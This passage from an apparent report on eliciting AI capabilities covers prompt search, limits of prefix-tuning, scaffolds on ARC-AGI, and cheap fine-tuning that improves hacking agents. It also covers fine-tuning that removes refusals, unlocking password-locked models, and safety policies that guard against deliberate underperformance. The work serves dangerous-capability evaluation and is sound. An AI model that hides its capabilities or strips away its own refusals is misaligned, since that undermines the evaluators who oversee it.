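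Later work has mostly tried to get more from each attempt. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) changed which failures the revising model reads. An early version filled each batch with the hardest and least covered examples, which often produced better prompts early in the search but did not reliably improve the final prompt. A revision that fixes the worst failures can break answers that were already right. The final method replaces at most one of the three examples in each batch with one chosen to target a known weakness.

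Across six tasks, AdaGEPA reached higher average validation scores than GEPA with the same number of attempts. In one study of dialogue systems, the prompts AdaGEPA found with half the budget did better on new conversations than those GEPA found with the full budget. The experiments used GPT-4.1 mini for the tasks and the newer GPT-5.1 to write the revisions, so someone with access to a strong model can use it to improve prompts for a weaker one. Chen and colleagues did not compare AdaGEPA with training the weights.

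### What prompts cannot change

Theory gives some reason to expect training to elicit more capability than prompting. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) studied prefix-tuning, which puts trained lists of numbers in front of the input at every layer of a model and leaves its weights fixed. Most prefixes have no equivalent in text, but every text prompt has an equivalent prefix, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to prompts.

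Attention heads decide how much each position in the text draws on every other position. Let Aᵢⱼ be the share of attention that position i gives to position j of the input. If a prefix takes a share aᵢ of that attention, the new value is

Aᵢⱼ × (1 − aᵢ).

Suppose a head divides its attention 60%, 30% and 10% among three words. A prefix that takes half of the attention leaves 30%, 15% and 5%, so the ratio between the words stays the same. If tᵢ was the head's output at position i without the prefix, a prefix of length one changes it to

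(1 − aᵢ) × tᵢ + aᵢ × v,

where v depends on the prefix but not on the input. The prefix pushes the output in a fixed direction, and the input affects only how hard it pushes. Fine-tuning can change the weights from which the head computes its attention, so it can make the head attend to different words.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small models. One had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order. After full fine-tuning on descending order, it sorted 85% of sequences correctly, but with a trained prefix instead, it got none right. Sorting in descending order requires the model to attend to the largest digits first, and the prefix couldn't make it do that.

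A second model had learned four tasks: sorting digits in either direction, and adding one or two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so it performed one at random. A prefix could make it do any of the four with 90% to 98% accuracy. In a deeper model trained on the same tasks, a prefix could also make the model sort the digits and then add one, a combination absent from its training, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurs. In a similar experiment, a LoRA reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trained values reached 0%.

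These results suggest that prompts can select and combine abilities but not add ones that need new patterns of attention. But the equations above hold exactly only within a single layer. A prefix changes the first layer's output, which can change what the second layer attends to. Petrov and colleagues argued that this indirect effect was weak, but left open how far their limits apply to large models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns in language models considerably and still performed badly, so something else may limit their performance.

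A few months later, the same three researchers qualified their conclusion in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), which proved that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) similarly shows that there is a single transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that can compute any computable function if given the right prompt.

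The later proofs don't show that an ordinary model can do this. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such results rely on specially designed transformers or on prompts made of freely chosen numbers. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that even a network with random, untrained weights can approximate a very broad class of functions, given a suitable prompt made of numbers. This is the dictionary problem in its purest form, because a random network contains no information about the task and the prompt must supply all of it.

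In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) describe how a trained model ordinarily behaves as if it had beliefs about which task it faces. These beliefs are based on the tasks in its original training, and a prompt is evidence that updates them. Evidence can raise a task's probability from 0.1% to 99%, but it can't raise it from zero. They conclude that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights.

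### Why nobody can certify the best prompt

Yu and colleagues also showed that finding the best ordinary text prompt for a given model and task is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This holds even for a task with a single question and answer. The proof uses an artificial model in which finding the best prompt requires solving a hard logic puzzle, so real models may be much easier to search. But an evaluator can't expect any general procedure to confirm that a search has found the best prompt.

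A prompt's effect also depends on its length. Yu and colleagues proved that if the answer is long enough, a much shorter prompt has little effect on the model's average error, because the prompt's influence fades as the answer goes on. If the prompt is far longer than the question and answer, the model tends to give the same answer to different questions of equal length that end in the same token. A prompt whose length is roughly proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some models.

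They also calculated how many examples are needed to ensure that a prompt's success rate on those examples is close to its success rate on new ones. To keep the gap within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence for all prompts of up to 100 tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary, their formula requires almost 900,000 examples. Real searches compare only a few prompts. For 20 prompts written without reference to the examples, a standard statistical bound requires about 330 examples, close to the 300 that GEPA used for validation on several tasks.

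### Searching over prompts and weights together

An evaluator can combine the two methods. In *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) searched for better prompts, ran the model on training problems, fine-tuned it on its own successful attempts, and in some versions searched for prompts again. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on school mathematics, a simple classification task, and questions that require information from several articles. Combining the methods beat fine-tuning alone by up to 60% and prompt search alone by up to 6%.

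The difference between those two figures suggests that most of the improvement came from the prompts. Fine-tuning alone probably did badly because the model had to learn from its own successes, and a poor prompt would produce fewer and worse ones. A better prompt therefore improves the training examples as well as the final answers. An evaluator who has good examples from another source would gain less from a better prompt.

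Ziems and colleagues (2025), whose software Agrawal and colleagues used for most of their GRPO runs, combined prompt search with reinforcement learning in *Multi-module GRPO*. This improved accuracy by 11% on average over the original model, and by 5% over prompt search alone. So GRPO helped once the prompt was good, although it had done little on GEPA's tasks when it started from a bare instruction.

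So a ceiling based on either method alone is likely to be too low. In these experiments, adding training to a good prompt search gained only about 5% or 6%, while skipping the prompt search sometimes lost much more. None of the experiments varied the layout of the input as the chess studies did, and alternating between the methods might not find the best layout. Suppose format A scores 50% before training and 65% after, while format B scores 40% before and 80% after. A search that starts with prompts will choose A and train on it. The trained model will probably still score higher with A than with B, so the search would miss the 80%.

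### Setup still matters for the newest models

In late 2026, even a strong model's performance could still depend heavily on how people set it up. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, identifies the adapted setup as a "provider adapter".

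ARC Prize had used an adapter of that name with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It was the scaffold that preserved the model's reasoning and condensed long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best score with the adapter was 99.9%, according to ARC Prize, far better than the newer model's score without it. On the standard scaffold, the newer model scored less than 8 points higher than the older one, while the adapter raised each model's score by about 30 points or more.

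The nature of the games helps explain why. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game as a compact set of logical statements and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. If the scaffold discards the reasoning behind a move, the model may have to work some of this out again from its notes.

The same two changes had already helped a weaker model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% in the official test, according to The Decoder. With OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out settings specific to one company so that it can compare models fairly.

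The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* seems to go too far in crediting GPT-6 Astra's high score to the software around the model. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter contains no solutions or rules for the games and lets the model keep what it has worked out for itself. A standard scaffold makes sense for ranking models, but it is a poor way to estimate the most a model can do. An evaluator who used only that scaffold would have reported about 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra, while a customer who turned on the right settings could have scored 30 points higher without searching for a prompt or training any weights.

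## How much performance does a small budget buy?

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much eight GPU-hours could improve a model at solving hacking puzzles. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor, here a high-end H100. Eight GPU-hours cost less than $36 at 2025 rental prices.

The model was a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 for programming, which anyone can download. The puzzles came from InterCode CTF, a collection from a competition for high-school students. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, each challenge hides a short piece of text, the flag, which players find by breaking a code or exploiting a flaw in a program. Wei and colleagues dropped ten puzzles that no longer worked, used 54 to develop their methods and kept 36 for the test. With an existing scaffold and up to 20 rounds of commands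 per puzzle, the model solved an average of 58% of the test puzzles in a single attempt at each.

They then tried five ways to raise this score without help from people or a stronger model. The only feedback was the output of the model's commands and whether the flag was correct.

| Method | How it works | Trains the weights? | What eight GPU-hours pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Start unsolved puzzles again from the beginning | No | Up to 33 attempts |
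| Longer runs | Allow more rounds of commands in each attempt | No | 5 attempts of 50 rounds |
| Prompt refinement | After a failure, the model writes advice for its next attempt | No | Up to 15 attempts |
| Self-training | Fine-tune the model on its own successes | Yes | One training run and up to 3 attempts |
| Workflow redesign | The model rewrites part of the scaffold's program | No | About 3 redesigns and a final test |

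Prompt refinement was the most effective method, raising the score by more than 40%, to above 0.81, or about eight more of the 36 puzzles solved. After each failure, the model read the record of its attempt and wrote one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. This advice went into the next prompt. The method needs new advice for every puzzle, so an attacker would have to start again with each new target. GEPA instead looks for one prompt that works across a whole task.

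Self-training needed few examples. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its 33 successful runs from one pass through the development puzzles. After five epochs, it did better on the test puzzles than the original model at every number of attempts. After ten epochs, it did better on first attempts at the development puzzles but worse when it had many attempts, because its attempts had become less varied. Thirty-three runs contain too little information to teach much about security, so the training probably made the model more reliably use what it already knew.

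Running the agent for more than about 40 rounds did not help. It often got stuck repeating the same command, and extra rounds did not get it unstuck.

### Comparing several tries with one

The 40% figure flatters the improved agent, because it compares success over as many as 15 attempts with the original agent's success on one. An invented case shows how much difference this can make. Suppose an agent always solves half the puzzles, solves another 32% of them one time in four, and never solves the remaining 18%. Its score on first attempts is

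0.50 + 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.58.

With 15 attempts at each puzzle, it would be

0.50 + 0.32 × (1 − 0.75^15) ≈ 0.82.

That is a gain of 41%, although nobody has improved the agent at all.

Prompt refinement still solved more puzzles when compared with the same number of ordinary attempts, which is a fairer test. But evaluators often allow many attempts. Wei and colleagues list seven earlier evaluations, in which OpenAI gave o3 and o4-mini 12 attempts and Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30. Compared with scores from that many attempts, the gain from the same $36 would be much smaller. None of the seven evaluations used prompt refinement, self-training or workflow redesign, so an outsider is more likely to find something new with those methods.

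Each extra attempt also helps less than the one before. In earlier work that Wei and colleagues cite, the share of problems solved within k attempts roughly follows

exp(a × k^(−b)),

where a is negative and b is positive. If the first attempt solves 58% and b is 0.5 (an invented value), four attempts solve 76%, 16 solve 87% and 64 solve 93%. The first three extra attempts gain 18 points, and the last 48 gain only six.

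### When an attempt cannot be repeated

Wei and colleagues also measured success on single attempts, because attackers cannot always retry, and found smaller gains than with repeated attempts. An attacker can restart a program on their own computer as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, and a company that notices one attack may block the next.

One reason is that the attacker can't use two of the five methods, making more attempts and refining the prompt after a failure, because both require another try at the same target. The attacker can still prepare beforehand, but this requires a copy of the target or similar systems to practice on, and it quickly uses up a small budget. Self-training took 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours: 1.7 to collect successes, 4.3 to train and 1.1 to test the result.

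Even the single-attempt results may overstate attackers' chances. The puzzles reset after every attempt, so Wei and colleagues could only approximate a one-shot attack by counting first tries. On a live system, the longer runs that helped here might set off an alarm. But an attacker who doesn't care which of 1,000 similar companies they break into can try each one once.

The $36 covers computing by people who already know which settings to use, but not their labor or failed runs. The study used one model for all its experiments, and its confidence intervals reflect variation between attempts but not the choice of just 36 puzzles. Finding a flag also makes success obvious, while many other harmful tasks have no such clear sign.

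### Earlier estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put many kinds of improvement on one scale. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is

C′ / C,

where C is the computing power that went into training the model, and C′ is the amount that would have produced an equally good model without the improvement. For example, other researchers had fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights, called Toolformer, to use a calculator and a search engine. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 20.

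Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20, which matches the range that AISI cites. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Whether a small actor can afford that depends on how much the model cost to train. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many small actors could pay $5,000, but few could pay $500,000.

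Other techniques mainly raise the cost of each use. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt required no training and gave a gain above 26 on one set of language tests. Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions also gave a gain above 26, on a mathematics test. Training the second model took about 0.05% of the computing power used to train the original model, but the method made each answer about 200 times as expensive. That increase matters very little to someone who needs one answer, although it matters a lot to a company with millions of users.

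Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running experiments, and they had little confidence in any single figure. A gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as good in general as one trained with 20 times the computing power, and they could not say how large the gain from combining techniques would be. Developers have already applied some of the techniques, so outsiders can no longer gain from adding them. For example, asking a model to think step by step was a prompting technique on the 2023 list and is now a built-in feature of many models, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

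Evaluators who worked on GPT-4 in the same period could improve it only a little beyond the developer's own training. They tested it as an agent on 195 tasks, such as fixing a server or building a simple website. With a basic scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and the June 2023 version succeeded 30% of the time. The evaluators then added better prompts, more tools, and a fine-tuned model that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. These additions raised the rate from 30% to 38%, but the increase could be due to chance.

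The evaluators' increase from 30% to 38% is a relative gain of 27%, which makes their result easier to reconcile with the 40% gain on the hacking puzzles. Their gain may also have been smaller because the agents could submit only one answer per task and the evaluators had only OpenAI's fine-tuning service, not the weights. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model, so an outsider's first effort may well reduce performance.

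### Outsiders who got more than the first testers

Later work on hacking has found larger gains. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) collects cases in which the first testers badly underestimated a model. Project Naptime's scaffold let GPT-4 Turbo exploit every buffer overflow in a benchmark and raised success on a harder kind of memory error from 24% to 76%.

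InterCode CTF's creators reported success rates of up to 40% on the benchmark. Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, reached 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks of work on its agent. Petrov and Volkov describe the 40% as a GPT-4o result too, but it must have come from an older model, because the benchmark dates from 2023 and GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Some of the gain therefore probably came from the newer model.

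Petrov and Volkov then asked whether a prize could get outsiders to do this work. In March 2025 they opened a 48-hour hacking contest to AI agents, with 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes. They set the difficulty so that their own older agent would solve about half the challenges, but it solved 14. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19, and the best came 20th among 403 teams, most of them human.

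The four top agents took very different amounts of work. The makers of CAI, the fastest, spent about 500 hours on its scaffold. The participant Imperturbable spent 17 hours adapting existing tools and rewriting prompts. Palisade entered Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made programming agent, with a prompt about hacking contests. None of these three descriptions mentions fine-tuning. The fourth agent came from a team that Petrov and Volkov list under leading AI developers, so not all the successful entrants were outsiders.

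The extra work on CAI made more difference in a larger contest the same month, where CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and Claude Code solved five. CAI placed in about the top 10% of more than 8,000 teams. About two-thirds of the challenges required connecting to other machines, which Palisade's setup was not designed to do. An evaluator who had seen only the first contest would have concluded that the 500 hours of work improved almost nothing except speed.

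The $7,500 is also a poor guide to the cost of this kind of elicitation. At $50 an hour, CAI's 500 hours would be worth $25,000 and Imperturbable's 17 hours $850. The organizers paid so little because most of the work was already done or the entrants were willing to do it anyway. They invited nine companies that build hacking agents, and none took part, though CAI's makers volunteered.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, third parties have also reportedly used scaffolds to get more hacking ability out of models than pre-release tests had measured. But the developer sometimes has the advantage. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games from 7.8% to 38.3% without any training.

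### Small teams and grid puzzles

ARC Prize also runs contests for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. The table shows results from late 2025 reported by ARC Prize (2025).

| System | What the team added | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nothing | 31% | $0.81 |
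| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's scaffold | Repeated revision of answers, no training | 54% | $31 |
| NVARC, winner of the contest | Fine-tuning of a small open model | 24% | $0.20 |

Poetiq's result is a clear case of elicitation because the company used the same model without further training. It gained 23 points and passed every commercial model on the leaderboard, but at 38 times the cost per puzzle. For 120 puzzles, the total would rise from about $97 to $3,720. A small actor who needs a few good answers could still afford this, and the method is public. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle.

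The contest winner shows how much training can achieve at a low cost per puzzle. According to NVIDIA, the team fine-tuned a model with only 4 billion weights. The 20 cents per puzzle covers running the finished system, but not preparing the training data or the training done before the contest. The two team members also work at NVIDIA, which makes the processors, so they may have had far more resources than a typical small actor.

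Most entrants scored far below the winner. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, reports 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. The winner scored 24%, the second team 16.5% and the fifth 6.5%. One would expect this pattern when many people try and only the best result counts.

### Better elicitation or a better model

A year later, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 91.25%. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% with systems that run offline. Yi-Chia Chen won, competing with a nonprofit project in Vienna. According to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the system used open-source AI and beat 3,542 other teams.

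The rise from 24% to 91% can't be attributed to better elicitation alone, because the teams of 2026 could start from much better models. For example, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes running Qwen3.8-27B, a newer open model with nearly seven times as many weights as NVARC's, within the contest's limits. The contest allows at most 12 hours on four L4 processors, which are cheaper than H100s.

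Two other 2026 results help separate the causes. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined NVARC's winning 2025 system with a program that searches for simple rules and contains no neural network. The combination scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.7%.

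People working without the newer models gained roughly 7 to 12 points over the previous year's winner, though the two years' scores come from different hidden puzzles. The other 55 points or so probably depended on better starting models and new ways of training and using them. Separating the effect of the models from that of the methods would require running the 2026 methods on the best open model of 2025.

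Training from scratch isn't elicitation, because there is no earlier ability to bring out, but it can take little compute on a narrow task. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights that solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles older and easier than ARC-AGI-2, after training on them. Training the model and producing its answers took a little over four hours on one H100. The same approach reached only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. If a harmful task were as narrow as these puzzles and had as many good examples, a small actor might not need a large model, and an upper bound on the large model's performance would not cover that risk.

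On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the teams credited better models for their gains. Tufa Labs won a prize in mid-2026 with Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights, in a light scaffold that let it write and run its own programs. According to ARC Prize, the team said the gains came from better base models and the ability to look at images, while hand-made tools hurt performance. The third-place entrant had built a framework for generating several possible moves and choosing among them, but got its best score with all of it turned off.

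Tufa Labs later won the contest with 72.6%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold, so a small team's offline system slightly outscored one of the strongest public models as officially tested. The comparison is loose, because contestants may tailor their scaffolds to the games, and GPT-6.2 Astra did much better with its adapter.

A scaffold tailored to one task may also be useless on others. The Decoder reported that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built scaffold scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's makers knew and 0% on one they didn't. An attacker with one known target, though, only needs the scaffold to work on that target.

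### What computing time costs

These projects also show roughly what it costs to rent a GPU. Wei and colleagues' budget comes to just under $4.50 an hour for an H100 at Amazon's 2025 prices. ARC Prize (2025) valued the computing power for one contest entry at about $50, or roughly $1 an hour per L4 if the run takes the full 12 hours. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small puzzle-solving model on an RTX 5090, a gaming card, in an hour and a half, or about 45 cents an hour.

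The computing for several of the experiments described so far would have cost very little at $4.50 an hour. This is a rough estimate because some of them used other high-end processors.

| Experiment | GPU-hours | Cost at $4.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a password-locked model with demonstrations | 1 | $4.50 |
| Unlocking one with reinforcement learning | 3 | $13.50 |
| Self-training on hacking puzzles, with data collection and testing | 7.1 | $32 |
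| Reinforcement learning on chess puzzles | 56 | $252 |

Searching for prompts cost about as much, at $14 per task for GEPA with GPT-4.1 mini. All of these costs are for single runs, so trying 20 combinations of settings would cost up to 20 times as much, or about $5,000 for the chess puzzles.

The models in the table have between 7 and 32 billion weights. The computing needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in use, so unlocking a model 100 times as large as the password-locked ones might still cost only around $450 with demonstrations and $1,350 with reinforcement learning. The harder part would be renting enough processors at once to hold the model and knowing how to run them together. Good demonstrations may also cost more than the training. If an expert charges $100 an hour and spends an hour on each demonstration, 300 demonstrations cost $30,000.

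## What this means for assessing a model's capabilities

An outsider can improve a small model's score for as little as a few dollars. An evaluator therefore has to estimate what many such people will achieve, which may be well above the evaluator's own result. European rules and the policies of the leading developers partly account for this, but their provisions on elicitation do not mention how the input is laid out.

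### What the rules and company policies require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part that covers elicitation, and it applies to the most advanced models. The table compares the chapter with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models.

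| Text | Whom the evaluator must match | Fine-tuning | Input search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The misuse actors in each risk scenario, and the expected use of the model | Named as an example | Prompt engineering named as an example |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | No stated group | Not named in the rules for accepting a risk | Not named there either |
| Google, April 2026 | People likely to build systems with the model | Covered at most by "other augmentations" | Covered at most by "other augmentations" |
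| Anthropic, July 2026 | No stated group | No requirement | No requirement |

The EU code has the strictest wording. Developers who sign it must use state-of-the-art elicitation, minimize the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, and guard against deliberate underperformance. Fine-tuning is only one of the code's suggested methods, but developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers. If those attackers can fine-tune the model, a developer who only prompted it would struggle to show that its elicitation matched theirs.

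When there are many attackers, what it means to match them is less clear. A team could be as skilled as any single attacker and still score lower than the best of 1,000. The code can be read as requiring the team to match either one attacker's skill or the best result among all of them. The second reading is stricter and requires either a much wider search or a larger safety margin.

The code requires a margin that accounts for under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and improvements after the test. Developers must also report how they elicited the model, include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would fail. For example, the case might fail if somebody published a scaffold that raised the score by ten points.

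Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed. The legal duties apply whether or not a developer has signed. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to request access to a model for its own tests, fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover, or ask it to withdraw the model, as the Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

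OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what people may get from a model in real use. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework took the same position, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. But OpenAI also uses test results to help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. A lower bound can't rule that out by itself, so the conclusion depends on the size of the safety margin. OpenAI commits only to "appropriate" margins and doesn't specify a size.

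Google tests models with scaffolds, extra computing power and other additions so that it can assess the systems people will probably build with them. It acknowledges that outsiders may work much harder to elicit a capability than it does to assess the risk, and concludes that its tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does and can use its own progress as evidence. Google also sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level, so that a model triggers a closer look before reaching that level.

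Anthropic formerly had numerical rules, set out in its 2023 policy, for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level. For a model that cost $50 million to train, the evaluator's budget would have been $500,000, a tenth of the combined budget of a thousand people with $5,000 each. If the buffer referred to training compute, it would have covered only the low end of the five- to twentyfold gains from elicitation that AISI cites.

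In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both numbers with a requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how later research would improve the results. It explained that specific methods go out of date, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say how large a buffer should be. The policy, rewritten in 2026, no longer has an elicitation standard. Anthropic now promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a tiered system for evaluating capabilities.

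METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies whose safety policies had provisions on accountability in late 2025, but only seven of those policies covered elicitation. Practice can differ from policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about their tests with the EU standard. The developers reported methods such as flexible limits on output length in hacking tests and scores over five attempts in tests related to weapons.

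### Guidance for evaluators and one attempt at a ceiling

METR's elicitation guidelines, first published in 2024, explain how to use a model's failures, which the company policies mostly do not. Evaluators read the failed attempts and separate spurious failures from real ones. A failure is spurious if modest further work would probably fix it, for example if the model refused or misused a tool. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks, and 15 of its 60 failures look spurious. Better elicitation might then raise the score to about 55%. This estimate is rough because fixing one mistake may reveal another, and somebody might find a way around a failure that looked real.

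Evaluators should estimate a model's capability separately for each kind of attacker that AISI's elicitation experiments represent. A single score would be too high for a novice who can only prompt the model or too low for a specialist who can train it.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI came closest to testing a whole model in this way. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, they fine-tuned it as a capable attacker might, first to stop it from refusing requests and then to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking. For biology they used reinforcement learning and gave the model access to a web browser, and for hacking they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges.

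The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. gpt-oss may have slightly increased what people could do in biology with downloadable models, but it did not advance the state of the art by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a much stronger test than prompting, because OpenAI used training methods and equipment that few small actors have. It is also rare for a developer to train a model to be dangerous before deciding whether to release the weights. But the result depends on OpenAI's choice of training tasks and covers only two kinds of harm. The model did worse than o3, but that does not set an upper limit on its capabilities. Outsiders could later combine the weights with better examples or scaffolds that did not exist in 2025, and the comparison does not measure how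 much they might gain.

### A procedure, applied to knitting patterns

The evidence on formats, training and search suggests the following procedure:

1. Name the actors, their number, access and budget, and the date until which the ceiling should hold.
2. Choose several input layouts that present the material differently, since rewording an instruction usually matters little after training.
3. Test every layout before training, with a search over instructions and with a few solved examples in the prompt.
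4. Train the model on each layout separately, with settings chosen for that layout, and test it on the same layout.
5. Raise the budget until the scores level off.
6. Repeat the best recipe several times on new problems and report every run.
7. Add a margin and explain each part of it.

A harmless task with invented numbers illustrates how this might work. A knitting pattern gives instructions row by row, some of which add or remove stitches, and the model has to work out how many stitches are on the needle at the end. A program can generate patterns and check the answers, but a knitter may notice a mistake only after hours of work, so only the model's first answer counts.

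The model has 7 billion weights. Its developer hosts it and sells fine-tuning as a service. The actors are 1,000 hobbyists with $1,000 each, and the ceiling must hold for six months. A score of 80% represents the level at which a developer would worry.

The evaluator tries four layouts and trains the model on each with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. The table shows accuracy in percent. Results for trained models are averages over three training runs.

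| Layout | Before training | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 22 | 38 | 45 | 46 |
| One row per line | 31 | 46 | 51 | 52 |
| Table with numbered rows | 25 | 41 | 55 | 59 |
| One message per row | 15 | 29 | 41 | 48 |

One row per line is the best layout before training, but the table overtakes it at 1,000 examples. An evaluator who had trained only on that first layout would have stopped at 52%. The table and separate-message layouts were still improving at 10,000 examples, so the evaluator trains the model on each with 30,000. The table reaches 60% and the separate messages reach 49%. Each gained only one point from tripling the examples, which the evaluator had decided in advance to count as leveling off.

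An automated search for better instructions then adds two points to the score of the model trained on tables. Five new training runs with this recipe score between 60% and 64% on 600 previously unused patterns, with an average of 62% and a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

The margin has three parts:

- **Lucky training runs: 5 points.** If all 1,000 hobbyists used the same recipe and the results followed a bell curve, the best run would be expected to score 1.6 × 3.24, or about 5 points, above the average.
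- **Measurement error: 4 points.** With 600 patterns and a score of 62%, the standard error is about 2 points, and the evaluator allows for two of them.
- **New methods and untried layouts: 7 points.** On the evaluator's last three models, outsiders beat the best measured score by 2, 3 and 7 points within six months. The evaluator uses the largest.

Adding these to the 62% average gives 78%, just below the level of concern. The evaluator can report that none of the 1,000 hobbyists is likely to get the model above 78% on first attempts in the next six months. The report should also include the average, so that readers can replace the 16-point margin with their own.

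If the evaluator had trained only on the paragraph layout, with 1,000 examples, the score would have been 45%, and the same margin would have put the ceiling at 61%. An average run of the better recipe would have scored above that ceiling.

If training on 10,000 examples takes four GPU-hours, the whole study costs about $900 at $4.50 per GPU-hour. That covers all 67 training runs, including trials of five learning rates for each layout before the main runs. One hobbyist could therefore repeat the study, so the evaluator's main advantages are careful work and a head start.

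With a model 100 times as large, the study might cost around $90,000, and a single run with 30,000 examples would cost $5,400. A hobbyist with $1,000 could afford a run with 1,000 examples but not one with 10,000. The evaluator would then have an advantage in resources, unless hobbyists pooled their money or somebody shared a trained model.

### Too little time and uncertain margins

The search over layouts is the weakest part of the example. If the four layouts had been a random sample and none had been much better than the rest, the evaluator could conclude from the formula for rare clusters, with 95% confidence, only that much better layouts make up no more than 53% of the total. A knitter could probably suggest better candidates than a random draw would, but four is still very few.

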